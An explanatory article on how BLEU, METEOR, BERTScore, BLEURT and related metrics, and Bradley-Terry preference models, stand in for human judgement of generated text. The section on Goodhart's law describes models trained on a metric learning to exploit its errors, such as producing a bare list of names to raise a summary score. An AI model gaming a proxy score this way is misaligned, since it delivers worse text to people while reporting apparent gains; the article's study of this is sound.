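# Learned preference models and the metrics BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT as proxies for human judgement of generated text

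## What a proxy for human judgement has to do

A proxy for human judgement is a computed score that stands in for people's opinion of a generated text. Readers ultimately decide whether a translation or summary is good, but collecting their judgements is slow and expensive, and a developer may want to compare thousands of texts in an afternoon. The metrics BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT all compare the generated text with a reference, a text that researchers take as a good answer. BLEU and METEOR match words, BERTScore matches numerical representations of words, and BLEURT uses a neural network that has learned from human ratings. A preference model is a different kind of proxy. It learns from people's choices between two texts, and developers use its scores to train chat assistants.

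The texts being judged come from language models, which generate one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different texts, and no step checks whether the whole text is good.

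Such a check is hard to write because good answers differ so much. "The council put off the vote until Friday" and "Councillors will not vote before Friday" may both be fair translations of one sentence, though they share few words. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" in the first leaves its wording almost the same but makes it wrong. More generally, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) say in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that the set of correct answers is large and usually unknown. That limits what any automatic metric can do and is why researchers still pay people to check the metrics.

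### The forms human judgement takes

Much of what researchers know about collecting such judgements comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run yearly competitions between translation systems since 2006. The simplest method is to ask for a number. WMT's first judges graded adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency on five-point scales, and from 2017 annotators gave a single rating from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. Numerical ratings are quick to collect, but they don't include reasons, and some annotators are stricter than others. WMT has tried to correct for differences in strictness by standardising each annotator's scores.

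Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, starts from the reasons. A trained annotator marks each faulty stretch of the translation (an error span), assigns it a category such as accuracy or style, and calls it minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the version that Freitag and colleagues worked out, a minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7. They had fixed the minor penalty at 1 and tried major penalties from 1 to 10; 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the power to tell systems apart. A minor punctuation slip costs only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse costs 25. (A segment is the unit of text that receives a score, usually a sentence or a paragraph.)

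MQM penalties add up over a text, so a text twice as long with twice as many errors scores twice as badly. This is one reason Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter method, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators still mark minor and major errors, but they don't categorize them. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks in view, and that score is the result, with no formula applied. In an English–German trial, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM, and the work did not require MQM specialists.

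Annotators can also choose the better of two texts, which spares them from deciding what a score of 70 means. Comparison is the usual method outside translation, and preference models learn from this kind of data. But a choice doesn't show whether the better text was excellent or just less bad, and a system compared only with strong ones will look weak unless a statistical model corrects for it. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the benefits of comparison without these drawbacks. Annotators see several translations of the same document together, but mark and score each one as in ESA. When they saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and they disagreed less. The quality of the neighbouring translations affected scores only very slightly. WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA scores as the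 standard for that year's automatic metrics.

### Disagreement between annotators

Two competent people often score the same text differently, whatever the method. In the main trial of contrastive ESA, two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 to 20 points on the 100-point scale, depending on how many translations were on the screen. Even when the same annotator scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of ESA annotators and found a correlation of 0.48 between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

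This noise limits how closely any proxy can agree with an annotator. Suppose that each annotator's score is the true quality of the text plus an independent error, and that both annotators' errors are equally large. If their scores correlate at r, then true quality accounts for a share r of the variance in each annotator's scores, and a proxy that reproduced true quality exactly would correlate with either annotator at only √r, which is about 0.69 when r = 0.48. A proxy can therefore agree with an annotator better than a second annotator does without having any insight that people lack. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers collected two human scores for most translations partly so that they could treat the second as a metric and compare the real metrics with it.

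The assumption that annotators' errors are independent is optimistic, because annotators can make the same mistakes. In WMT's 2020 Chinese–English ratings, crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine entries. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators annotate the same material with MQM, that translation came second of ten, behind only another human translation. Collecting more crowd ratings would have made the first result more precise without correcting it. A proxy's agreement with human judgement therefore always depends on who the annotators were and what instructions they followed.

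### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement between a metric and human judgement at two levels. Segment-level agreement is agreement on individual texts. System-level agreement is whether the metric and people rank systems in the same order when each system's scores are averaged over many texts. Agreement can be high at one level and low at the other, as an example with invented scores shows. Systems A and B have each translated the same five texts, and both the annotators and the metric score the translations from 0 to 100.

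| Text | Human score, A | Human score, B | Metric score, A | Metric score, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 61 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 64 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 71 | 55 |
| 5 | 95 | 50 | 80 | 52 |
| Mean | 80 | 65 | 68.2 | 59.6 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a plot of metric scores against human scores lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. A few extreme cases can dominate it. Over the ten translations in the table, the correlation is 0.52, but without text 5 it is −0.25. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one point raises the correlation to 0.99.

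Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. It equals (C − D) divided by the number of pairs of texts compared, where C is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. WMT usually compares only translations of the same source text, which leaves five pairs here. The metric and people agree on text 5 and disagree on texts 1, 2 and 4, and the human scores tie on text 3, so tau is (1 − 3)/5 = −0.4.

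Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do. It is easier to read than tau and, without ties, equals (tau + 1)/2. At the system level, the table has only one pair, A and B, and the metric orders it correctly, so accuracy is 1. At the segment level, accuracy is 1/5.

Ties need care because they are common in human scores but rare in the scores of learned metrics. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, 53% of the pairs had tied MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error, while one leading learned metric produced ties in 0.7% of pairs. The segment accuracy that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, and that WMT now uses, counts a pair as correct if the metric and human scores give the same order or both tie. To avoid penalising metrics for fine-grained scores that rarely tie exactly, a procedure called tie calibration treats any metric difference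 below a threshold as a tie, using the threshold that maximises the metric's accuracy on the data at hand. In the table, a threshold just above 6 points turns the metric's results for texts 1, 2 and 3 into ties. The result for text 3 is then correct, which doubles accuracy to 0.4, the highest this metric can reach.

For systems, plain pairwise accuracy has a different weakness: it treats a hair's breadth like a landslide. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes account of how firmly the scores support each ranking. For every source text, swap the labels "A" and "B" or leave them, at random, and recompute the difference between the two averages. After many repetitions, the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one is a p-value.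 A value of 0.01 is strong evidence that A is better, 0.99 is strong evidence for B, and at 0.5 nothing separates the two. The calculation yields one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's, and the pair of systems contributes

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

to an average over all pairs of systems. Five texts allow only 32 ways of swapping labels. Four of them match or beat the human difference and five match or beat the metric's, so the p-values are 0.125 and 0.156, and soft pairwise accuracy is 0.97.

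The same metric thus scores 0.97 on systems and at most 0.4 on segments. Its mistakes on single texts largely cancel in the averages, and it is right on text 5, where the gap between the systems is widest. Averaging does not remove an error that always favours the same system. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy that year and dropped Pearson correlation, because people mostly use metrics for ranking and seldom for estimating absolute quality.

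### Measuring texts and serving as a target

All of these measures test only how well a proxy scores existing texts. Developers also use proxies as targets. They generate several texts and keep the highest-scoring one, or they adjust the generating model so that its texts score higher.

The table shows how differently a metric can perform in the two roles. Suppose a developer sees that the metric ranks A above B, as people do, and so uses it to choose the better translation of each text. The metric picks B's version of texts 1 and 2 and A's version of the others. Compared with using A throughout, the average metric score rises from 68.2 to 69.6, but the average human score falls from 80 to 72, slightly below the 72.5 that choosing at random would give on average.

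In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in the 1970s about monetary policy, but it also applies to scores for generated text. A score can be treated as quality plus error. In a test of agreement with human judgement, texts are not selected for their scores, so much of the error averages out. A search for the highest score selects for large errors that raise the score as well as for quality. If error is independent of quality, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a text that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points above average in quality.

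Optimising a metric is harmless, if sometimes disappointing, while a higher score still means a better text. Quality falls only when the search reaches texts whose faults the metric rewards. For example, a metric for news summaries might count how many people named in the article also appear in the summary. Among summaries by competent writers, this count may track quality quite well, because careless writers leave people out. But a model trained on the count can end up producing a list of names. The sample used to validate the metric contained no such list, so the metric's earlier agreement with people is no evidence that it scores lists correctly. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, falls.

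In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), WMT's organisers warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select their outputs, and that the human ranking would replace it. Lavie and colleagues later recalculated each metric's agreement with human judgements using only systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The soft pairwise accuracy of COMET-22, a learned metric that other systems were likely to have been tuned on, rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while BLEU's hardly changed. This fits Goodhart's law but does not prove it, because the smaller set of systems may also have been easier to rank. A control metric that uses only the translation, without source or reference, improved even more. Lavie and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to evaluate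 a system with any metric used in its training.

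## How BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT score a text

The four metrics differ in what they count as a match between a generated text (the candidate) and its reference. Suppose a system has translated a hospital leaflet, and the reference for one sentence is "the patient should not take the drug before the operation".

Candidate A is "the patient should take the drug before the operation". It leaves out one word, which reverses the instruction and could harm the patient. Candidate B is "before surgery patients must avoid this medicine", which gives the right instruction in almost entirely different words. Any reader who knew the leaflet's purpose would choose B.

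Precision and recall recur in the formulas. Precision is the share of the candidate that has a match in the reference, so extra or wrong words lower it. Recall is the share of the reference that has a match in the candidate, so missing words lower it. All nine words of A occur in the reference, so its single-word precision is 9/9. They cover only nine of the reference's ten words, so its recall is 9/10.

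### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures the precision of n-grams, which are runs of one to four words. Simple precision would give the candidate "the the the the" a score of 4/4 on single words, because "the" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" three times, so the candidate scores 3/4.

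Dropping "not" from the middle of the sentence creates a join between "should" and "take" that the reference lacks, and every n-gram of A that spans the join fails to match:

| n | n-grams in A | Matched | Unmatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | "should take" |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | "patient should take", "should take the" |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | "the patient should take", "patient should take the", "should take the drug" |

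BLEU combines the four precisions in a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision usually drops steeply as n grows, and in an ordinary average the single words would dominate. For A the result is

(9/9 × 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) = 0.748.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates. "The drug" has perfect precision for one-word and two-word runs but leaves out nearly everything. BLEU discourages this with a brevity penalty. If the candidate has c words, the reference has r, and c < r, BLEU multiplies the mean by e^(1 − r/c); otherwise it leaves the mean unchanged. For A the penalty is e^(1 − 10/9) = 0.895, and the final score is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

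Candidate B shares a single word with the reference, "before". None of its two-word runs match, so one factor in the product is zero and BLEU is zero. Many programs avoid such zeros by smoothing the counts. One common method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total number of runs, for runs of two or more words. A then scores 0.70 and B scores 0.11, so the ranking is still wrong.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set rather than single sentences, so it adds up the matches and totals over all the texts before it divides. If A and B together made up a test set of two, the precisions would be 10/16, 7/14, 5/12 and 3/10, the brevity penalty would compare 16 words with 20, and BLEU would be 0.35. B's missing matches lower the score but don't reduce it to zero. Because BLEU combines the counts before dividing, an average of sentence scores is not the BLEU score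 of a system.

BLEU can use several references, and counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. Adding the reference "before surgery patients must not take this medicine" raises B's score from 0 to 0.42. The score therefore depends heavily on which wordings the translators chose. Many test sets have only one reference, and BLEU can then give a good paraphrase the same score as an unrelated sentence.

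The formula also does not measure how much a word matters. Removing "take" instead of "not" leaves the ungrammatical "the patient should not the drug before the operation", which gets the same BLEU score of 0.67. Removing the opening "the" gives 0.895, because it creates no unmatched word sequences and only the brevity penalty applies. Candidate A loses points for a gap in the middle of the sentence, not for reversing the instruction.

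### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several faults they saw in BLEU. BLEU leaves out recall and compensates with a penalty based only on length. It uses longer n-grams as an indirect check on word order. Its geometric mean can also make the score of a single sentence meaningless, as it does for B.

METEOR starts with an alignment, which pairs each word with at most one word of the other text. By default it builds the alignment in three stages:

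1. It pairs identical words.
2. It pairs words that become identical once a program called the Porter stemmer has stripped their endings, such as "patients" and "patient".
3. It pairs synonyms, using WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning.

Each stage works only on words that earlier stages left unpaired, and makes as many pairs as it can. If several ways are possible, METEOR uses the one with the fewest crossings. (If one text is written above the other, with lines joining the paired words, a crossing is a point where two lines meet.) The rule matters for Candidate A because "the" occurs three times in each text, which allows nine possible pairs. The rule pairs the first "the" in one text with the first in the other, the second with the second, and the third with the third.

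From the alignment METEOR computes single-word precision P and recall R, and combines them in a weighted mean:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P).

This is a harmonic mean in which recall has nine times the weight of precision. For A, P is 1 and R is 0.9, so Fmean is 9/9.9, or 0.909.

Word order comes in through a separate penalty. METEOR groups the paired words into chunks, using as few as possible. A chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The penalty is

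0.5 × (number of chunks / number of paired words)³,

and the score is Fmean × (1 − penalty). A has two chunks, "the patient should" and "take the drug before the operation", and nine paired words. Its penalty is 0.5 × (2/9)³, or about 0.005, and its METEOR score is 0.90. Because of the cube, the penalty is tiny for a text with a few long chunks. It rises to its maximum, half of Fmean, when no two paired words are adjacent in both texts.

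Candidate B now scores above zero, because "before" matches exactly and "patients" matches after stemming. P is 2/7, R is 2/10 and Fmean is 0.21. The two words are apart and in reverse order, so they form two chunks, the penalty is at its maximum and the score is 0.10. If the dictionary also pairs "surgery" with "operation", the score rises to 0.15. Synonyms of single words do not help with "must avoid" for "should not take", because two words replace three and none has an exact equivalent in the other phrase.

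A few more candidates show how little either formula has to do with the seriousness of an error:

| Candidate | BLEU | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, which drops "not" | 0.669 | 0.904 |
| The reference without "take" | 0.669 | 0.904 |
| The reference with "this drug" for "the drug" | 0.658 | 0.895 |
| B, the correct paraphrase | 0 | 0.103 |

BLEU and METEOR both score the harmless change from "the drug" to "this drug" lower than the deletion that reverses the instruction. This is because a replaced word lowers METEOR's precision as well as its recall, and leaves BLEU with an unmatched word as well as unmatched word sequences.

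Because METEOR weights recall more heavily than precision, it also penalises an added "not" much less than a missing one, though either error misinforms the patient. If the leaflet had instead told patients to take the drug, so that A's wording was the reference, and a system had inserted "not", recall would be perfect, precision would be 9/10, and METEOR would be 0.98.

METEOR has changed since 2005. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) describe a version that matches paraphrases more precisely, including whole phrases, and distinguishes content words from function words. Phrase matching should raise B's score if the paraphrase table contains the right entries. Distinguishing function words could make the scoring of A worse, because if a metric gives them less weight and counts "not" among them, dropping "not" lowers the score even less than before.

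### BERTScore

A dictionary lists only the synonyms that somebody has entered. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces the dictionary with a language model, usually BERT or a relative of it. BERT learns by filling in blanked-out words in large amounts of text. For each token, it produces a contextual embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that depends on the surrounding words. "Operation" near "patient" gets a different vector from "operation" near "army", and the vector for the medical sense should be close to the one for "surgery".

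BERTScore measures the closeness of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The model reads the reference and the candidate separately. BERTScore then compares every reference token x with every candidate token y, and lets each token take its best match in the other text:

- Recall R is the average, over the reference tokens, of the highest cosine with any candidate token.
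- Precision P is the average, over the candidate tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the usual single score.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each token with the most similar one in the other text regardless of the other matches. Several candidate tokens may therefore match the same reference token, which METEOR's alignment does not allow and BLEU's clipping limits. Zhang and colleagues also tried finding the best overall matching for the sentence, but this was not consistently better.

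Every token in candidate A has an identical word in the reference, so precision should be high. For recall, nine of the ten reference words have an identical word in A, and "not" is matched to the nearest token. If identical words had a cosine of exactly 1 and "not" had a cosine of 0 with everything in A, recall would be 0.9, precision 1 and F1 0.95. Real scores will differ. The vector for "take" is not quite the same in "should not take" as in "should take", so omitting "not" also slightly lowers the cosines of its neighbours. This gives BERTScore a way to detect the reversal that BLEU and METEOR lack, but it still averages the evidence over the whole sentence.

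B should do much better than under the older metrics. "Surgery" can match "operation", "medicine" can match "drug", and "patients" can match "patient" without a dictionary. Placing "before surgery" at the front lowers the score only insofar as position and context alter the vectors. The weak point is again "must avoid", because "should", "not" and "take" are each matched separately, and no step compares the whole phrase "should not take" with "avoid".

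Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 pairs of reference and translation from most to least similar, once by human scores and once by each metric. Among the examples they give, the closest to A has the reference "His car was still running in the driveway" and a translation that leaves out "running". BERTScore ranked this pair 49th and BLEU ranked it 71st, but people ranked it 299th. A counterpart to B is the translation "In fact, several variables play a role", where the reference has "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play". People ranked that pair 30th, BERTScore 446th and BLEU 552nd. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because the rankings disagreed so much, so the examples illustrate possible errors but don't show how common they are. They also found that BERTScore had trouble with factual errors, such as "English" for "German language" or "Tuesday" for "Monday". This is probably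 because words of the same kind occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors, even when their meanings are incompatible.

The PAWS dataset tests sensitivity to word order more systematically. It mixes true paraphrases with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a metric scores a randomly chosen true paraphrase above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would achieve 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527, METEOR 0.532 and BERTScore 0.685, while a classifier trained on such examples reached 0.831. On ordinary pairs of questions, without the deliberate scrambling, the three metrics were close together, at 0.707, 0.755 and 0.761 respectively. The context in BERTScore's vectors therefore helps it detect changes in word order, but it still gets nearly a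 third of the PAWS comparisons wrong.

Users can also weight the tokens by rarity, because rare words often carry more of the meaning. The weight, called inverse document frequency or idf, is the negative log of the share of references that contain the token. Negation is an exception to the idea that rarer words matter more. If "not" occurs in one reference in ten and "drug" in one in a thousand, "not" gets a third of the weight of "drug". Zhang and colleagues found that idf clearly helped for image captions but only sometimes for translation, and they left it off by default.

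BERTScore values are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences have fairly high cosine similarities. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled score, (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. For one English–German translation system, this turned 0.867 into 0.656, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking. The scores also depend on which model and which of its layers supply the vectors. Middle layers tended to work better than the last one, and the 17th worked best in the 24-layer model that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English. A BERTScore value therefore means little unless the user reports the model and settings.

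### BLEURT

BERTScore takes its vectors from a trained network but combines them by a formula that people wrote. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, let the network learn the combination as well. BERT reads the reference and the candidate together, as one sequence, so the vector for each token can depend on both texts. At the front of the sequence is a special marker whose vector v serves as a summary of the pair. BLEURT's score is a linear function of it,

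score = W·v + b,

where W is a learned list of weights and b a learned constant. Training adjusts these and the whole of BERT to reduce the squared difference between the score and a human rating. This is regression, as when one fits a line to points, but with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. Nothing in the formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. Its scale comes from the ratings, and a BLEURT score of 0.6 has no relation to a BLEU score of 0.6.

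Ratings are scarce. For the 2017 test, Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 of them for training, and a network of this size can easily fit the peculiarities of so small a sample. They therefore added a stage between BERT's ordinary training and the ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

- They blanked out words, singly or in runs, and had BERT fill the gaps, which produces fluent sentences with different content.
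- They translated sentences into another language and back by machine, which produces paraphrases and also realistic translation errors.
- They deleted random words from about 30% of the resulting sentences, to imitate truncated or empty output.

BLEURT first learned to predict measurements computed automatically for these pairs, without human ratings. They include the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, the probability that one sentence is a round-trip translation of the other, and the output of an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The network was also trained to identify which pairs came from round-trip translation. When Sellam and colleagues removed these signals one at a time, they found that BERTScore, entailment and the translation probabilities had helped, while BLEU and ROUGE had slightly worsened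 the results. They fine-tuned the network on human ratings only after this first stage of training.

The synthetic stage matters most when the texts to be scored are better than those in the training data, as happens when translation systems improve. Sellam and colleagues simulated this by training BLEURT on poorly rated translations and testing it on highly rated ones. As they widened this gap in quality, BLEURT soon agreed with people less than BLEU did if it had skipped the synthetic stage, but otherwise it agreed with them more than the older metrics did in all but the most extreme setting.

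Unlike the other three metrics, BLEURT can in principle learn that a missing "not" is worse than a missing "the". Candidate A looks like one of the synthetic pairs with a deleted word, and an entailment classifier should label it a contradiction. But the pair's BLEU and BERTScore signals would be high. Such pairs must also have been rare, because the number of deleted words varied uniformly up to the length of the sentence. For a ten-word sentence with one "not", the procedure would delete only that word about once in a hundred tries. How much BLEURT lowers A's score then depends on whether the human ratings included enough translations in which one small word reversed the meaning. BLEURT's design alone can't settle this, and Sellam and colleagues report no test of it.

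The synthetic stage should help with texts like B. Round-trip translation produces paraphrases with new words and a new order, and the entailment signal shows that they keep the meaning. Because the network compares the two sentences jointly, it can also learn that "avoid" corresponds to the phrase "should not take". BERTScore matches individual words, so it cannot match a word to a whole phrase.

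This flexibility makes it impossible to predict from the formula how BLEURT will score a text. Anyone can recompute a BLEU or METEOR score by hand and find the n-gram or chunk responsible, but BLEURT returns a single number with no explanation. It has to extrapolate when it scores texts unlike the altered Wikipedia sentences and rated translations it was trained on, and a model trained to maximise BLEURT can learn to produce texts that exploit errors in this extrapolation. The original version covers only English. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to 14 language pairs with ratings and 4 without.

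### What the metrics require

BLEU needs the least machinery, which helps to explain why it has lasted. The others trade simplicity for better matching:

| Requirement | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one reference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stemmer and synonym dictionary | no | yes | no | no |
| Pretrained language model | no | no | yes | yes |
| Human ratings | no | to tune constants | to choose the layer | to train the metric |

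These requirements limit the languages in which a metric can be used. Zhang and colleagues reported that METEOR's full resources were available for five languages and some of them for eleven more, while a multilingual version of BERT covered 104. BERTScore was slower than BLEU but still fairly quick, taking 15.6 seconds on a graphics processor to score a test set of 2,998 sentences, compared with 5.4 seconds for a common BLEU program.

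All four metrics compare the candidate with the reference, and none uses the source text that the system had to translate. A mistake in the reference therefore counts as correct. If the translator of the leaflet had accidentally left out "not", candidate A would be identical to the reference, and BLEU and BERTScore would both give it a perfect score of 1.

A metric can give misleading scores even when its reference is correct. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which "his" could refer to either man. The grammar of the target language may force a translator to choose one, and a metric that compares candidates with that translation will favour the same choice. Gain and colleagues argue that such a metric measures agreement with one translator, whereas accuracy is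 a relation between a translation and its source. This objection is weaker outside translation, because open-ended writing may have no source whose meaning it must preserve. The problem is then that one reference represents few of the possible good answers.

### ROUGE, chrF, COMET, MetricX and CometKiwi

Later experiments also use five other metrics. ROUGE, the traditional metric for summaries, counts how many of the reference's n-grams occur in the candidate, so it emphasises recall, whereas BLEU emphasises precision. A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Candidate A has a recall of 0.9 both by words and by longest sequence. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so "patients" and "patient" largely match without a stemmer. This is useful for languages in which words have many endings.

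*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a learned metric for translation that uses the source as well as the reference. A multilingual language model turns the source, the candidate and the reference into one vector each. A second, smaller network then predicts a human score from the candidate's vector, the reference's vector, and the products and differences of the candidate's vector with each of the other two. Rei, Stewart and colleagues left out the source's own vector because including it hardly helped.

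COMET takes the source as an input, but its score depends much more on the reference. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. For German–English, COMET's average score was 0.890 with the right inputs, 0.846 with a wrong source and 0.428 with a wrong reference. Across the language pairs, the wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source, and it had the larger effect in 99.54% of the examples. Unrelated references hardly ever occur in practice, so the experiment measures what COMET relies on, not how often its scores are wrong. It suggests that a flawed reference could distort COMET's score even when the flaw is evident from the source.

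MetricX is Google's family of learned translation metrics. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025) describes a version built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model. It learns first from direct assessment scores, then from a mixture of these and MQM scores. It can score a translation from the source alone or from the source and a reference together. Its training data also includes artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because human-rated data contains too few of them. Some versions of MetricX predict a penalty like MQM's, so a lower score is better.

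CometKiwi is a quality estimation metric, which means it uses no reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) trained a multilingual model to predict human scores from the source and the translation, processed together as BLEURT processes a reference and a candidate. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger version whose scores agreed more closely with human scores. For the leaflet, CometKiwi would compare candidates A and B with the original sentence, so the reference translator's choice between "operation" and "surgery" would not affect their scores. It also works on sentences that nobody has translated yet, so developers can use it to choose among a system's outputs as well as to evaluate them.

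## How a preference model is learned from human choices

Unlike BLEURT, a preference model learns from choices alone, so nobody has to assign a number or write a reference. Researchers also call it a reward model, because its score can serve as the reward when they train another model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The procedure has four steps:

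1. Sample two texts for the same prompt, such as two summaries of one post.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Give a language model a new output that produces one number for a text.
4. Train the network so that the difference between the two numbers predicts the person's choice.

For the third step, researchers replace the model's token probabilities with a weighted sum of the numbers in its last vector, much as in BLEURT. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to write summaries, so only the weights of this sum began as random numbers. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the study with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). Their program takes the score at the marker that ends the text. In this kind of network, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the end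 marker can reflect the whole post and summary.

### From two scores to a predicted choice

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts for the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

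Equal scores give 0.5. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen text preferred to rejected text).

Suppose the prompt asks for a translation of the hospital leaflet, and the samples are the two candidates from the previous section: A, which drops "not", and B, the correct paraphrase. The labeller chooses B. If the network currently gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers B is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Training then adjusts the weights to raise B's score relative to A's, with a strength equal to 1 minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, here 0.31. If the labeller had chosen A, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have raised A's score relative to B's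 with a strength of 0.69.

| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring text | Loss if the labeller chooses it | Loss if the labeller chooses the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so widening every gap between scores without limit does not minimise it. If 69 people in 100 would choose B, the average loss is lowest when B scores 0.8 higher than the other text. The gap therefore estimates how strongly people prefer one text. But most pairs get only one label, so the network has to estimate such proportions from similar pairs.

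### Why only differences carry meaning

Adding 100 to both scores, so that 1.2 and 0.4 become 101.2 and 100.4, would not change the prediction or the loss. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the training data never compare answers to different prompts. A summary scoring 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary scoring 0.4 for a different post. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, but this doesn't make scores for different posts comparable.

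The size of the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds. A gap of 0.8 gives B odds of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. Doubling all the scores would leave every ranking unchanged but raise the predicted probability that B is preferred from 0.69 to 0.83.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the learned score approaches the true one, up to an added constant. The result is also a reason to compare texts of similar quality. Whether two texts' scores differ by 5 or by 8, the better text is expected to win more than 99 times in 100, so it would take a great many labels to tell which gap is correct.

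The proof assumes that a single true score exists and that people choose according to the formula. A group whose members want different things from a summary can violate this assumption. One majority may prefer summary A to B, another may prefer B to C, and a third may prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### How Stiennon and colleagues collected the choices

Earlier work had produced summaries that the labellers considered good but the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, with brevity and style near the bottom.

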